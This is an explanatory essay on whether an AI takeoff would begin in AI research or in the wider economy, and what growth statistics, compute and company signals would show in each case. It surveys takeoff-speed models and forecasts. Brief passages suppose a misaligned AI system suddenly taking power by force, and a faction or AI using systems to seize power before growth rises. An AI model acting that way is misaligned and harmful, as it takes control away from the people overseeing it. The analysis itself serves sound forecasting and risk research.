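# What observers would see in a research-first or an economy-first AI takeoff

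## The two orderings and why they would look different

An AI takeoff is a period when progress in AI, or its effect on the world, speeds up sharply. Researchers disagree about whether one is coming, how fast it would be and where it would begin. It could begin inside the companies that build AI, while shops, hospitals and factories carry on much as before. Or it could begin in the wider economy, with AI doing more and more ordinary paid work for years before the systems themselves start improving unusually fast.

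In a research-first takeoff, AI systems take over AI research, and capabilities surge before AI has large effects on the wider economy. In the research loop that drives this takeoff, better AI improves algorithms, which make better AI, with no need for economic growth in between. In an economy-first takeoff, broad automation visibly raises output and pays for more computing power before capabilities surge. This takeoff is driven by an economic loop, in which better AI raises output or revenue, which pays for computing power and data, which make better AI.

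Two invented timelines show how differently these would look from outside. Their dates and growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

Suppose that one January an AI company's systems are writing nearly all its code and designing most of its experiments. By summer its researchers make as much progress in three months as they used to make in a year. Outsiders see new models arriving a little faster and scoring higher on tests, but the company keeps its best system for its own staff. The following winter that system outperforms human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work. Meanwhile, national output has grown by 2 or 3 percent, as in most years, and unemployment has hardly moved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario of this kind, AI 2027, in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario's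 takeoff as happening during 2027, starting with full automation of coding and ending with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically everything.

Suppose instead that AI gets good enough at bookkeeping, customer service and routine office work that millions of employers adopt it. Over four years, the AI companies' revenue multiplies, output per hour of work grows twice as fast as before, and some occupations shrink so quickly that the job losses decide elections. The money goes into chip factories, power stations and data centres. By the sixth year, world output is growing at 8 percent a year. AI systems learn to do all of a top researcher's job only after this, when there is perhaps a hundred times as much computing power to train them on.

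### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Much of the confusion about signs of takeoff comes from using one word for two things, which Tom Davidson separated in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. Capability takeoff is about how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is about how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. In economic terms, Davidson counts an effect as significant when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services produced in a year. A transformative effect is a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

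A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but Davidson described how either could be faster than the other. Regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks might keep very capable systems out of the economy. If those barriers took decades to fall, the impact would be slow even though capabilities had risen quickly. Alternatively, firms might adopt advanced AI with less delay than they adopted earlier, less capable systems, and then impact would rise more steeply than capability. In the extreme case, regulators block nearly all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, suddenly takes power by force.

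Limited physical equipment alone can leave economic output far behind AI capability. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. Building a house, for example, takes physical inputs that cognitive labour can't replace.

The two takeoffs also need different measures. For capability, Davidson chose the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts as readily automatable only if reorganising the work around AI would be profitable, organisations could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. He then asked how long this share would take to rise from 20 to 100 percent. The share measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone deploys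 it, and Davidson admitted that there is no straightforward way to observe it. Statistical offices publish GDP on a schedule, but AI affects GDP only once people have put it to productive use.

The two orderings differ in the relative timing of the capability takeoff and the impact takeoff. In the research-first case, the capability takeoff comes well before the impact takeoff, while in the economy-first case, a good part of the impact comes before the steepest rise in capability.

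### How growth statistics became the test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, did much to establish the habit of looking for takeoff in growth figures. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would probably be slow, because before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He turned this into a test, quoted in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

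A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a doubling in one year means 100 percent. At the recent rate of about 3 percent, world output takes about 24 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change on record. The definition is about speed, but it also suggests an order of events. If weaker systems transform the economy on the way to stronger ones, growth accelerates before the most powerful AI exists, and anyone tracking output gets years of warning.

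Davidson generalized the idea by comparing each doubling time with the next. If doublings took 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the successive ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He called ratios of 4 or more fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he used, no ratio after the year 1100 exceeds 2.7, and the last ratio of 2 or more was for the doubling that ended in 1913. A drop from 24-year to 6-year doublings would therefore be a sharper break than the industrial revolution.

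Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt change than Christiano did, and the two argued about it at length. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Others objected to using GDP as the measure. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI before economic growth sped up at all. Davidson conceded much of this. He called economic metrics lagging indicators of capability, and he reported GDP measures but gave more weight to capability measures.

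In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence on that schedule would almost certainly come before world output completed a four-year doubling, the signal he proposed watching for in 2018. After three years of 3 percent growth, output would have to grow by more than 80 percent in the fourth year to complete the doubling.

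### Who expects which ordering

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI may well take over AI research and development before most other work. Its authors include Davidson and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. It puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett) instead expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs first, and the great acceleration in science and technology to follow.

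The two milestones could easily fall in the same year on the AI Futures Project's numbers, so research might lead the economy by months rather than decades. Erdil, who has since moved to Google DeepMind, still doubts the research loop but does not dismiss it. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

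Mixed cases are possible. Davidson simulated one in which AI automates software research, hardware research and the general economy together, with the research somewhat easier to automate. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, the median run takes 2.9 years to go from automating 20 percent of tasks in the general economy to automating 100 percent, and 4.3 years for the same range in software and hardware research. The research period is longer because it starts sooner. If AI research is much easier to automate than the general economy, AI will already have automated most AI research by the time it can automate a fifth of the economy.

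### The quantities in each loop

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and it doesn't always rise with GDP. GDP rises when more people take jobs, even if nobody works any better. A firm that replaces half its staff with AI and sells as much as before raises productivity without adding to GDP. US labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, according to official figures cited by Erdil and Barnett. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 37 years. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings.

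The central technical quantity is computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute produces new models, and Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas. Inference compute runs the finished models, either for customers or for the company's own research. Many of the same chips can do any of these jobs, so companies have some choice in how to divide them. A research-first company would move chips towards experiments and in-house AI researchers, while an economy-first company would sell most of its inference to customers. Outsiders seldom see how a company divides its compute, and Chan and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring companies to report it.

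How much a company gets from its chips depends on algorithmic efficiency, the capability it can extract from a given amount of compute. Davidson gives the example that one operation spent on training with 2025 algorithms may be worth ten with the algorithms of 2020. He combines the ingredients into what he calls effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

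If algorithms become twice as good, chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar and spending doubles, effective compute rises sixfold. The research loop improves algorithms, which can advance as fast as researchers, human or artificial, find better methods. The economic loop mainly increases spending, and it also improves chips through investment in the chip industry, but new factories and data centres take years to build.

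GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, separates "better algorithms" into two kinds of progress. Capability improvements let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and efficiency improvements let it do more research per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. In his model, the research loop needs both kinds of improvement to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while compute and human labour stay fixed. This is a much stricter condition than AI making researchers faster.

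Economists measure the strength of each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of US output with respect to labour at around 0.6. If employers had 10 percent more labour, from people or from AI that could fully substitute for them, and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by only about 6 percent, because the extra workers would share the same machines and buildings. A loop accelerates only if its links are together strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns of this kind.

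### Which signs would come in time

The ordering decides which of these quantities would move early enough to be useful. In a research-first takeoff, the earliest evidence would be how much of the research AI does and how fast the algorithms are improving, and that evidence would be inside a handful of companies. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally before anyone else does, and that AI could take over a substantial part of the research without any outward sign. Public tests would show the change later, when companies released the models, or not at all if they didn't release them. GDP would respond last, because firms first have to buy AI, reorganise around it and learn to rely on it (the diffusion lag), and statisticians then have to collect and publish the figures. In the first invented timeline, where the surge takes about a year, the first growth figure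 with a clear trace of AI would probably appear after the company had its superhuman system.

An economy-first takeoff would be easy to notice, because revenue, productivity and employment would all shift years before capabilities surged, and most of the evidence would be public. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to displace many workers and change public opinion about AI before growth becomes explosive. Figures from inside the companies would be less informative. A laboratory might truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code even though a shortage of chips for experiments kept its overall progress from speeding up.

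An observer who watches GDP because they expect the economy to move first could miss a research-first takeoff. Growth of 2 or 3 percent a year is good evidence that no economy-first takeoff is far along. It is very weak evidence against a research-first takeoff, because growth would look just as ordinary in the months when AI systems were taking over the research.

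## How capabilities could surge while the economy barely changes

AI can speed up AI research without causing a takeoff. If AI doubles the speed of a company's researchers but later models add nothing more, progress stays at the faster pace or slows again as good ideas run out. In a research-first takeoff, the speed-up has to keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which it would.

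### The research loop, step by step

The loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define by the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. By this measure, efficiency at the level of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the chips it already has. That model then does more of the research, or does it better, so algorithmic improvements come faster.

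Past discoveries also affect that rate directly, whether or not AI does any research. They may supply tools for further discoveries, but they also use up the easy gains. One example from GovAI is removing duplicated text from training data, which researchers can do only once. Cunningham and colleagues treat this direct effect as a second, smaller loop and add it to the main one. With staff and compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating when

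self-feedback elasticity + (capability elasticity × research elasticity) > 1

The capability elasticity is the percentage gain in capability from a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency. The research elasticity is the percentage rise in the rate of algorithmic improvement from a 1 percent gain in capability. The self-feedback elasticity is the percentage change in that rate from a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency, with capability held fixed.

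The threshold is one because growth is proportional. If efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a month, it grows by 10 percent a month. At 200, they have to add more than 20 a month for efficiency to grow faster than before. So growth speeds up only if the monthly gain more than doubles each time efficiency doubles.

Some invented numbers show how small the difference between speeding up and slowing down can be. With a self-feedback elasticity of 0.2, a capability elasticity of 2 and a research elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 13 percent, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If the research elasticity is 0.5 instead, the total is 1.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. An outsider who knew only that AI was making a company's researchers more productive could not tell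 which case applied.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the self-feedback elasticity is well below one, so AI would have to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it does not do so yet, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

A loop can also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each taking half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total from 100 to 55. Cutting it to zero reduces the total to 50, and no further gains are possible until AI learns to improve the other process. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the low-level programs that run a chip's arithmetic already use 50 percent of its capacity, nobody can improve them more than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call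 this pattern a growth spurt, and for its first few months it would look just like the start of a takeoff.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

The condition does not include economic output. The loop depends on AI being good at improving algorithms, and it would run just as fast if the same AI were useless at nursing or selling insurance. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output. Only the narrow ones feed back into the research, so algorithmic progress can accelerate while output does not.

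They admit that the clean split is a simplification. A narrow acceleration would more plausibly cover every kind of task where a computer can easily check the answer, including much of mathematics and most programming. Some of that work is worth a lot of money, so a few industries might change quickly while most barely change.

Broad capabilities accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them at nearly the same rate. Take the percentage gain in broad capability from 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency, and call it the pass-through. The extra condition concerns what Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 percent. For broad capabilities to accelerate, the total has to exceed one even after adding this term:

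self-feedback elasticity + (capability elasticity × research elasticity) + superelasticity > 1

If the pass-through is constant, the superelasticity is zero and broad capabilities accelerate whenever algorithms do. If the superelasticity is instead −0.3 at the company whose first two terms came to 1.2, the total is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then speeds up algorithmic progress by 15 percent but cuts the pass-through by 19 percent. As a result, broad capabilities keep improving, but the rate of improvement falls by about 7 percent with each doubling.

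A shortage of data is the most likely reason for the pass-through to shrink. Chan and colleagues note that in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a program can check immediately whether an attempt worked. AI research has the same advantage, since an AI system can change some code, run it and measure whether training got faster. In biology, feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Much office work is probably more like biology, since it can take months to find out whether a sales plan or a legal strategy was any good.

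AI research may itself need broad skills. Choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment takes judgement, which researchers call taste, and no program can score it. If research stalls without taste, a narrow acceleration will stop early, and AI that can do all of the research will also be able to do many other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously but still think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become broad. A system that only optimises benchmarks might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, which would also help with messy work.

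### How fast the loop could run

To estimate speed, Chan and colleagues start with a company that has fully automated its research, so its effective research workforce grows in proportion to the quality of its software. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a working day. At that rate, a company with those chips would start with the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of about ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

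Whether such a workforce keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above one, each round of progress enlarges the workforce by more than the next round requires, and if it is below one, progress slows. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI research to estimate r, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9.

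Averaged over the subfields, these estimates imply that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. The next takes about 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Without acceleration, nine doublings would have taken 40 months.

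If the series continues, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within the next two months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. People who use such models think the models describe part of the path and then stop applying.

The 17-month figure depends on a surprisingly high value for the main loop. In terms of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the averaged estimates give a self-feedback elasticity of about zero and a main-loop elasticity of 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Growth models usually put the main-loop elasticity at 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If it is reduced to 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is a small difference for anyone waiting for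 annual growth statistics.

A bigger problem is that r might be below one. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions behind the whole debate "shakier than most people realize". For example, they measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to algorithms may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

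Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60 percent chance that the software surge would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. GovAI's model has the advantage of not assuming full automation. For acceleration to sustain itself in this model, r must exceed one for both capability, where the central estimate is 3.45, and efficiency, where it is 1.07. Because the efficiency estimate is so close to the threshold, acceleration sustains itself in only 49 percent of the simulations. That figure also assumes no shortage of compute for experiments.

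### Experiments, leftover tasks and training time

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. If a company had 20 million AI researchers but the same chips as before, most of the researchers could end up waiting to run experiments. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for instance by helping researchers choose better ideas to test or learn more from small trials.

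Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily compute and researchers can replace each other in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution, which is above one when each input can readily replace the other and below one when each is of little use alone. When they treated all research compute alike, the estimate was 2.58, which would allow AI-driven research to keep speeding itself up. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, it fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would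 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

These opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training, every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected. If it changed, the second estimate could be badly off, because the assumption holds constant the number of large experiments each company could run. If the second model is right, more efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the limit that compute places on research. They reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also raise the standard of the frontier models that the experiments have to imitate.

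Capabilities might surge even if compute is a real bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula under which research needs both compute and thinking, and neither can fully replace the other. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold, so a year's worth would take about 12 days. If the limit were much lower, a company would have to buy more chips to keep accelerating, and its progress would again depend on customers and investors.

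Tasks that AI can't do cause a similar problem. In GovAI's model, research tasks depend on one another, so human researchers crowd into whatever AI leaves undone, and their work there limits the overall pace. Under the model's central settings, unlimited AI labour raises total research only about sixfold if it covers half of the tasks, but about 370-fold if it covers 90 percent. A report that AI does half of a company's research is therefore compatible with quite modest acceleration, because most of the possible speedup comes from automating the last few tasks.

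Training runs take time, too, and more researchers don't necessarily shorten them. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. He illustrates it with an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, and so their own speed, in each round. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no round can take less than three months, the pace stops rising after the fourth doubling, and speed then doubles every three months, which is still a 16-fold gain every year. Growth can keep accelerating if each three-month round brings a bigger gain than the last, but speed never becomes infinite. Long training runs would thus prevent an infinite rise, but capabilities could still grow far faster than anything in the economy.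 Companies can also shorten some rounds by improving an existing model after its main training instead of starting again.

### Why GDP would hardly move

Few people do this research. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 10,000 researchers in total, at a cost of $1 million each per year. That comes to $10 billion a year, or about 0.03 percent of the roughly $31 trillion US economy. If AI made each researcher ten times as productive, statisticians who valued the extra research at the old price would add $90 billion to GDP. That is a one-time increase of about 0.3 percent, and an ordinary revision to a quarter's growth figure can be larger.

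In practice even the 0.3 percent would not appear. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at what the company spends on it, so if the researchers' pay stays the same, the measured value of their work does too, however much they discover. At $1 million each, 20 million human researchers would cost $20 trillion a year, almost two thirds of US GDP, but for an AI workforce the accounts would show only what the company paid for chips, buildings and electricity. The research loop can run for a while on chips the company already owns, and a better training algorithm adds to GDP only once the company has sold a model that uses it.

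### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* without relying on the research loop. He focused on the date of what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI capabilities would cause both this event and faster economic growth, but the two could depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Kokotajlo concluded that anyone who expects the two events to come together has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match, and he thought the point of no return would probably come first.

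Several of his scenarios depend on cost and time. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a political faction could find a single system worth $1 million a day. Growth also requires new products, factories and robots, and established firms obstruct it. A seizure of power might face none of these obstacles. Rival states might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it. Or research tools might improve so fast that much more dangerous ones exist before the first have affected growth.

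As a historical precedent, he noted that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter challenged the precedent, arguing that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, which would have multiplied it about 4,000 times if sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000. From 1500 to 1700 it grew by 0.39 percent a year. The commenter compared this to present-day US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with things getting clearly strange during the second doubling. Kokotajlo answered that an observer might have attributed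 the growth before 1700 to recovery from disasters, but he accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth ought to come first. Kokotajlo replied that a few useful applications don't accelerate the world economy. AI would have to take over an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent, and by then it might well have the skills for at least one kind of catastrophe. By acceleration he meant growth of 9 percent a year or more, so there could be a lot of profitable AI before then. He therefore agreed that the market value of AI companies would be a better gauge than GDP, though still not a great one.

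Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. In Kokotajlo's later account of their conversation, Christiano argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy a system and accelerate the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. But Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, quoted a textbook on economic growth in which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt write that a major technology may lower output at first because it requires costly restructuring, as steam engines, electric generators, lasers and computers all did.

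Christiano's point is strong for AI that companies sell as soon as they have it. It is weaker in a research-first takeoff, because a company has good reasons to keep its best system for its own research and may be only weeks away from a substantially better one. Kokotajlo's argument shows that the decisive events could happen without showing up in GDP, but not how likely that is. The strength of the research loop matters more to that likelihood than the events of 1700 do.

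### What observers would see, in order

The first changes would happen inside the companies. AI would do more of the research, and the companies would use more of their chips to run it. Algorithms would then start improving faster than the growth in staff and compute could explain. The last change matters most because the first two would also occur at a company whose loop totals 0.8.

People outside AI companies would notice progress in tasks that computers can check. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to bring advances in software, games and mathematics, and perhaps breakthroughs in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. New models might match older ones at a fraction of the cost. If a company held back its best systems, outsiders would see less of this progress, and the gap between its internal and public models would widen. Economic growth, employment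 and productivity would look ordinary throughout.

Two outcomes would then be possible. In a growth spurt, progress on checkable tasks would slow within months as the easy algorithms reached their limits, with no visible effect on GDP. If the loop kept going and the gains carried over to broad capabilities, AI would start to improve quickly at work that can't be checked automatically, such as running a project or dealing with a difficult client. On Chan and colleagues' central numbers, research would reach ten times its old pace about a year and a half after full automation. Broad capabilities might surge in the same period or later.

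The economy would respond only once such systems were on sale and cost less than the workers they could replace. Growth could then pick up within months, given Christiano's view of product cycles. Kokotajlo described a case where the lag lasts several years and research gets so far ahead that annual growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period of growth near 30 percent. At 300 percent, output quadruples in a year, which is about as much as cognitive labour alone could raise it in Davidson's growth model. Any further growth would have to wait for new machines and buildings.

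## How growth and reinvestment could come before a capability surge

In an economy-first takeoff, AI earns money by doing ordinary work, and that money pays for new machines and buildings early on. Anyone who expects this ordering has to explain why AI wouldn't transform its own research first. Erdil and Barnett argue that research contributes less to growth than AI industry leaders assume, and that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks.

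### Erdil and Barnett's argument

US output per hour grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for publicly funded research, based on an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. By this estimate, research explains 0.4 points, or about 20 percent of the growth. Most of the rest came from extra capital, and some from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

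The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and capital's contribution to growth was also about five times that of private research. The spending gap is wider for labour, since employers spend roughly 20 times as much on workers in general as on researchers. Erdil and Barnett think a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably about five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Some economists credit research with all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, but even their estimates imply an effect of only about 0.3% for research. An AI company that wanted the most revenue would therefore sell AI that does ordinary jobs.

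The argument about skills draws on O*NET, a US survey of what people do at work, which lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning, which they took to include writing, coding and mathematics, was enough for only six of the 14 tasks, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks include preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment and directing long studies. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and again much of the work required physical presence or complex use of a computer.

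To do a researcher's whole job, AI would therefore need agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. It would also need long-context coherence, the ability to keep a large project consistent from beginning to end. Erdil and Barnett reason that AI with these abilities could already do most other jobs, and that employers would have automated many routine jobs by then.

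Erdil and Barnett treat AI research separately because it needs no physical laboratory experiments. If thinking were the only input, they would consider a self-accelerating software loop about as likely as not. But they expect a shortage of compute for experiments to stop the loop, and they use US manufacturing as a guide to how severe the shortage might be. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If thinking and experiments replace each other no more easily than that, and start with equal weight, the standard formula implies that unlimited researchers would raise research output only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

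### Objections and replies

Most of the growth figures concern where AI's economic value will come from, but the largest source of value may not be what AI automates first. Suppose an AI worker costs $200,000 a year to run. A company would use it in place of a researcher who costs $1 million a year, but not in place of a clerk who costs $50,000. If the first capable systems are expensive and scarce, AI companies may use them for their own research even though clerical work is a far larger market.

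AI research has other features that suit early automation. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, which isn't true in surgery. Few regulations require a person to do the work, and AI companies understand this job better than any other and have detailed records of how their own staff do it. The survey of medical scientists is weak evidence against any of this, because much of their work is physical. The only part of the skills argument that still holds is the point about agency and long projects, which also applies to AI research.

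Critics also doubt that past growth can show what abundant research would achieve. Research has always been scarce, because human scientists take decades to train and can concentrate for only a few hours a day. Erdil and Barnett consider a related objection, that the data underestimate research's contribution because firms capture little of its benefit and researchers duplicate each other's work. They find this plausible in principle, but they doubt research could explain most of the differences in productivity between countries and periods, because so many other factors contribute.

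Another objection is that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to GDP. Barnett answers that his thesis concerns economic output, and that technological progress depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside the laboratory. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't settle whether research or the wider economy would be automated first. A government that wanted better weapons or chips might automate research in those fields first, whatever the effect on output.

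One piece of Erdil and Barnett's evidence is now dated. They observed that software libraries and AI coding tools had automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating science. But they wrote in 2025, when coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks by themselves, had only just appeared.

There is a larger gap between what AI could do and what employers use it for. Suppose AI that can do all of a top researcher's work could also do most office jobs. The AI company could put it to work on research within days, while other employers would need years to reorganise around it. Capabilities could then surge before the economy changed much, even if the skills argument is right. For the economy to go first, AI has to become good enough for routine jobs several years before it can do all of the research. Erdil and Barnett expect such a period, in which AI takes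 over jobs incrementally "over several years or even decades", but their evidence about skills can't show how long it would last.

### How growth feeds back into capabilities

The economic loop begins when more capable AI raises output, which Cunningham and colleagues note can mean either a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. The loop is already running at company scale, where better models bring in revenue that pays for chips. This could speed up capability gains without a large effect on GDP, so observers would see this kind of takeoff in company accounts well before they saw it in national accounts.

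The extra money then buys computing power. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. If that chip could do the work of a human professional, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and investment in chip production would soar. More investment also pays for better chips. According to the historical estimates the article uses, doubling investment in semiconductors has raised computing power about fivefold.

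More compute then raises capabilities. A company that doubles its stock of chips, and still divides them evenly between training and inference, can run twice as many copies of its models and also train better ones, so its revenue might more than double. Competition could drive prices down, and customers could run out of profitable uses, but 80,000 Hours judges that neither has yet stopped revenue from growing faster than compute. Growth also produces data, because as more businesses use AI for their daily work, they generate more records that developers can use for training.

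The loop is much stronger if AI can fully replace workers, because owners can then reinvest output in labour as well as equipment. If the elasticity of output is 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, doubling the machines and buildings alone raises output by only 32 percent, because the same number of people have to work with all of them. If the owners can also build twice as many workers, output doubles, and they can repeat the process. 80,000 Hours cites a calculation by Epoch AI researchers in which a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 pushes growth to 30 percent a year.

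Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, finds a robust result that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if machines never did any research. Automating research would hasten the change but might not be enough to cause it. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that broad automation is important. But it doesn't show whether AI will fully automate production before it fully automates AI research, and production includes physical work that requires robots.

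Limits on physical supply could slow the loop. 80,000 Hours puts AI data centres' share of electricity at about 1 percent. If their use doubled every year, after seven years it would exceed all the electricity the world generates today.

### The three-part condition

With compute and data growing, Cunningham and colleagues have to add two economic loops to the research loop. Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself when

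research loop + indirect economic loop + direct economic loop > 1

The terms are

- research loop = research elasticity × capability elasticity ÷ (1 − self-feedback elasticity)
- indirect economic loop = output elasticity × (training-compute elasticity + data elasticity)
- direct economic loop = output elasticity × capability elasticity × (experimental-compute elasticity + inference-compute elasticity) ÷ (1 − self-feedback elasticity)

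The output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent gain in capabilities. The training-compute and data elasticities measure how much capabilities gain from 1 percent more training compute or data. The experimental-compute and inference-compute elasticities measure how much faster algorithms improve with 1 percent more experimental or inference compute. The research, capability and self-feedback elasticities also appear in the condition for the research loop alone.

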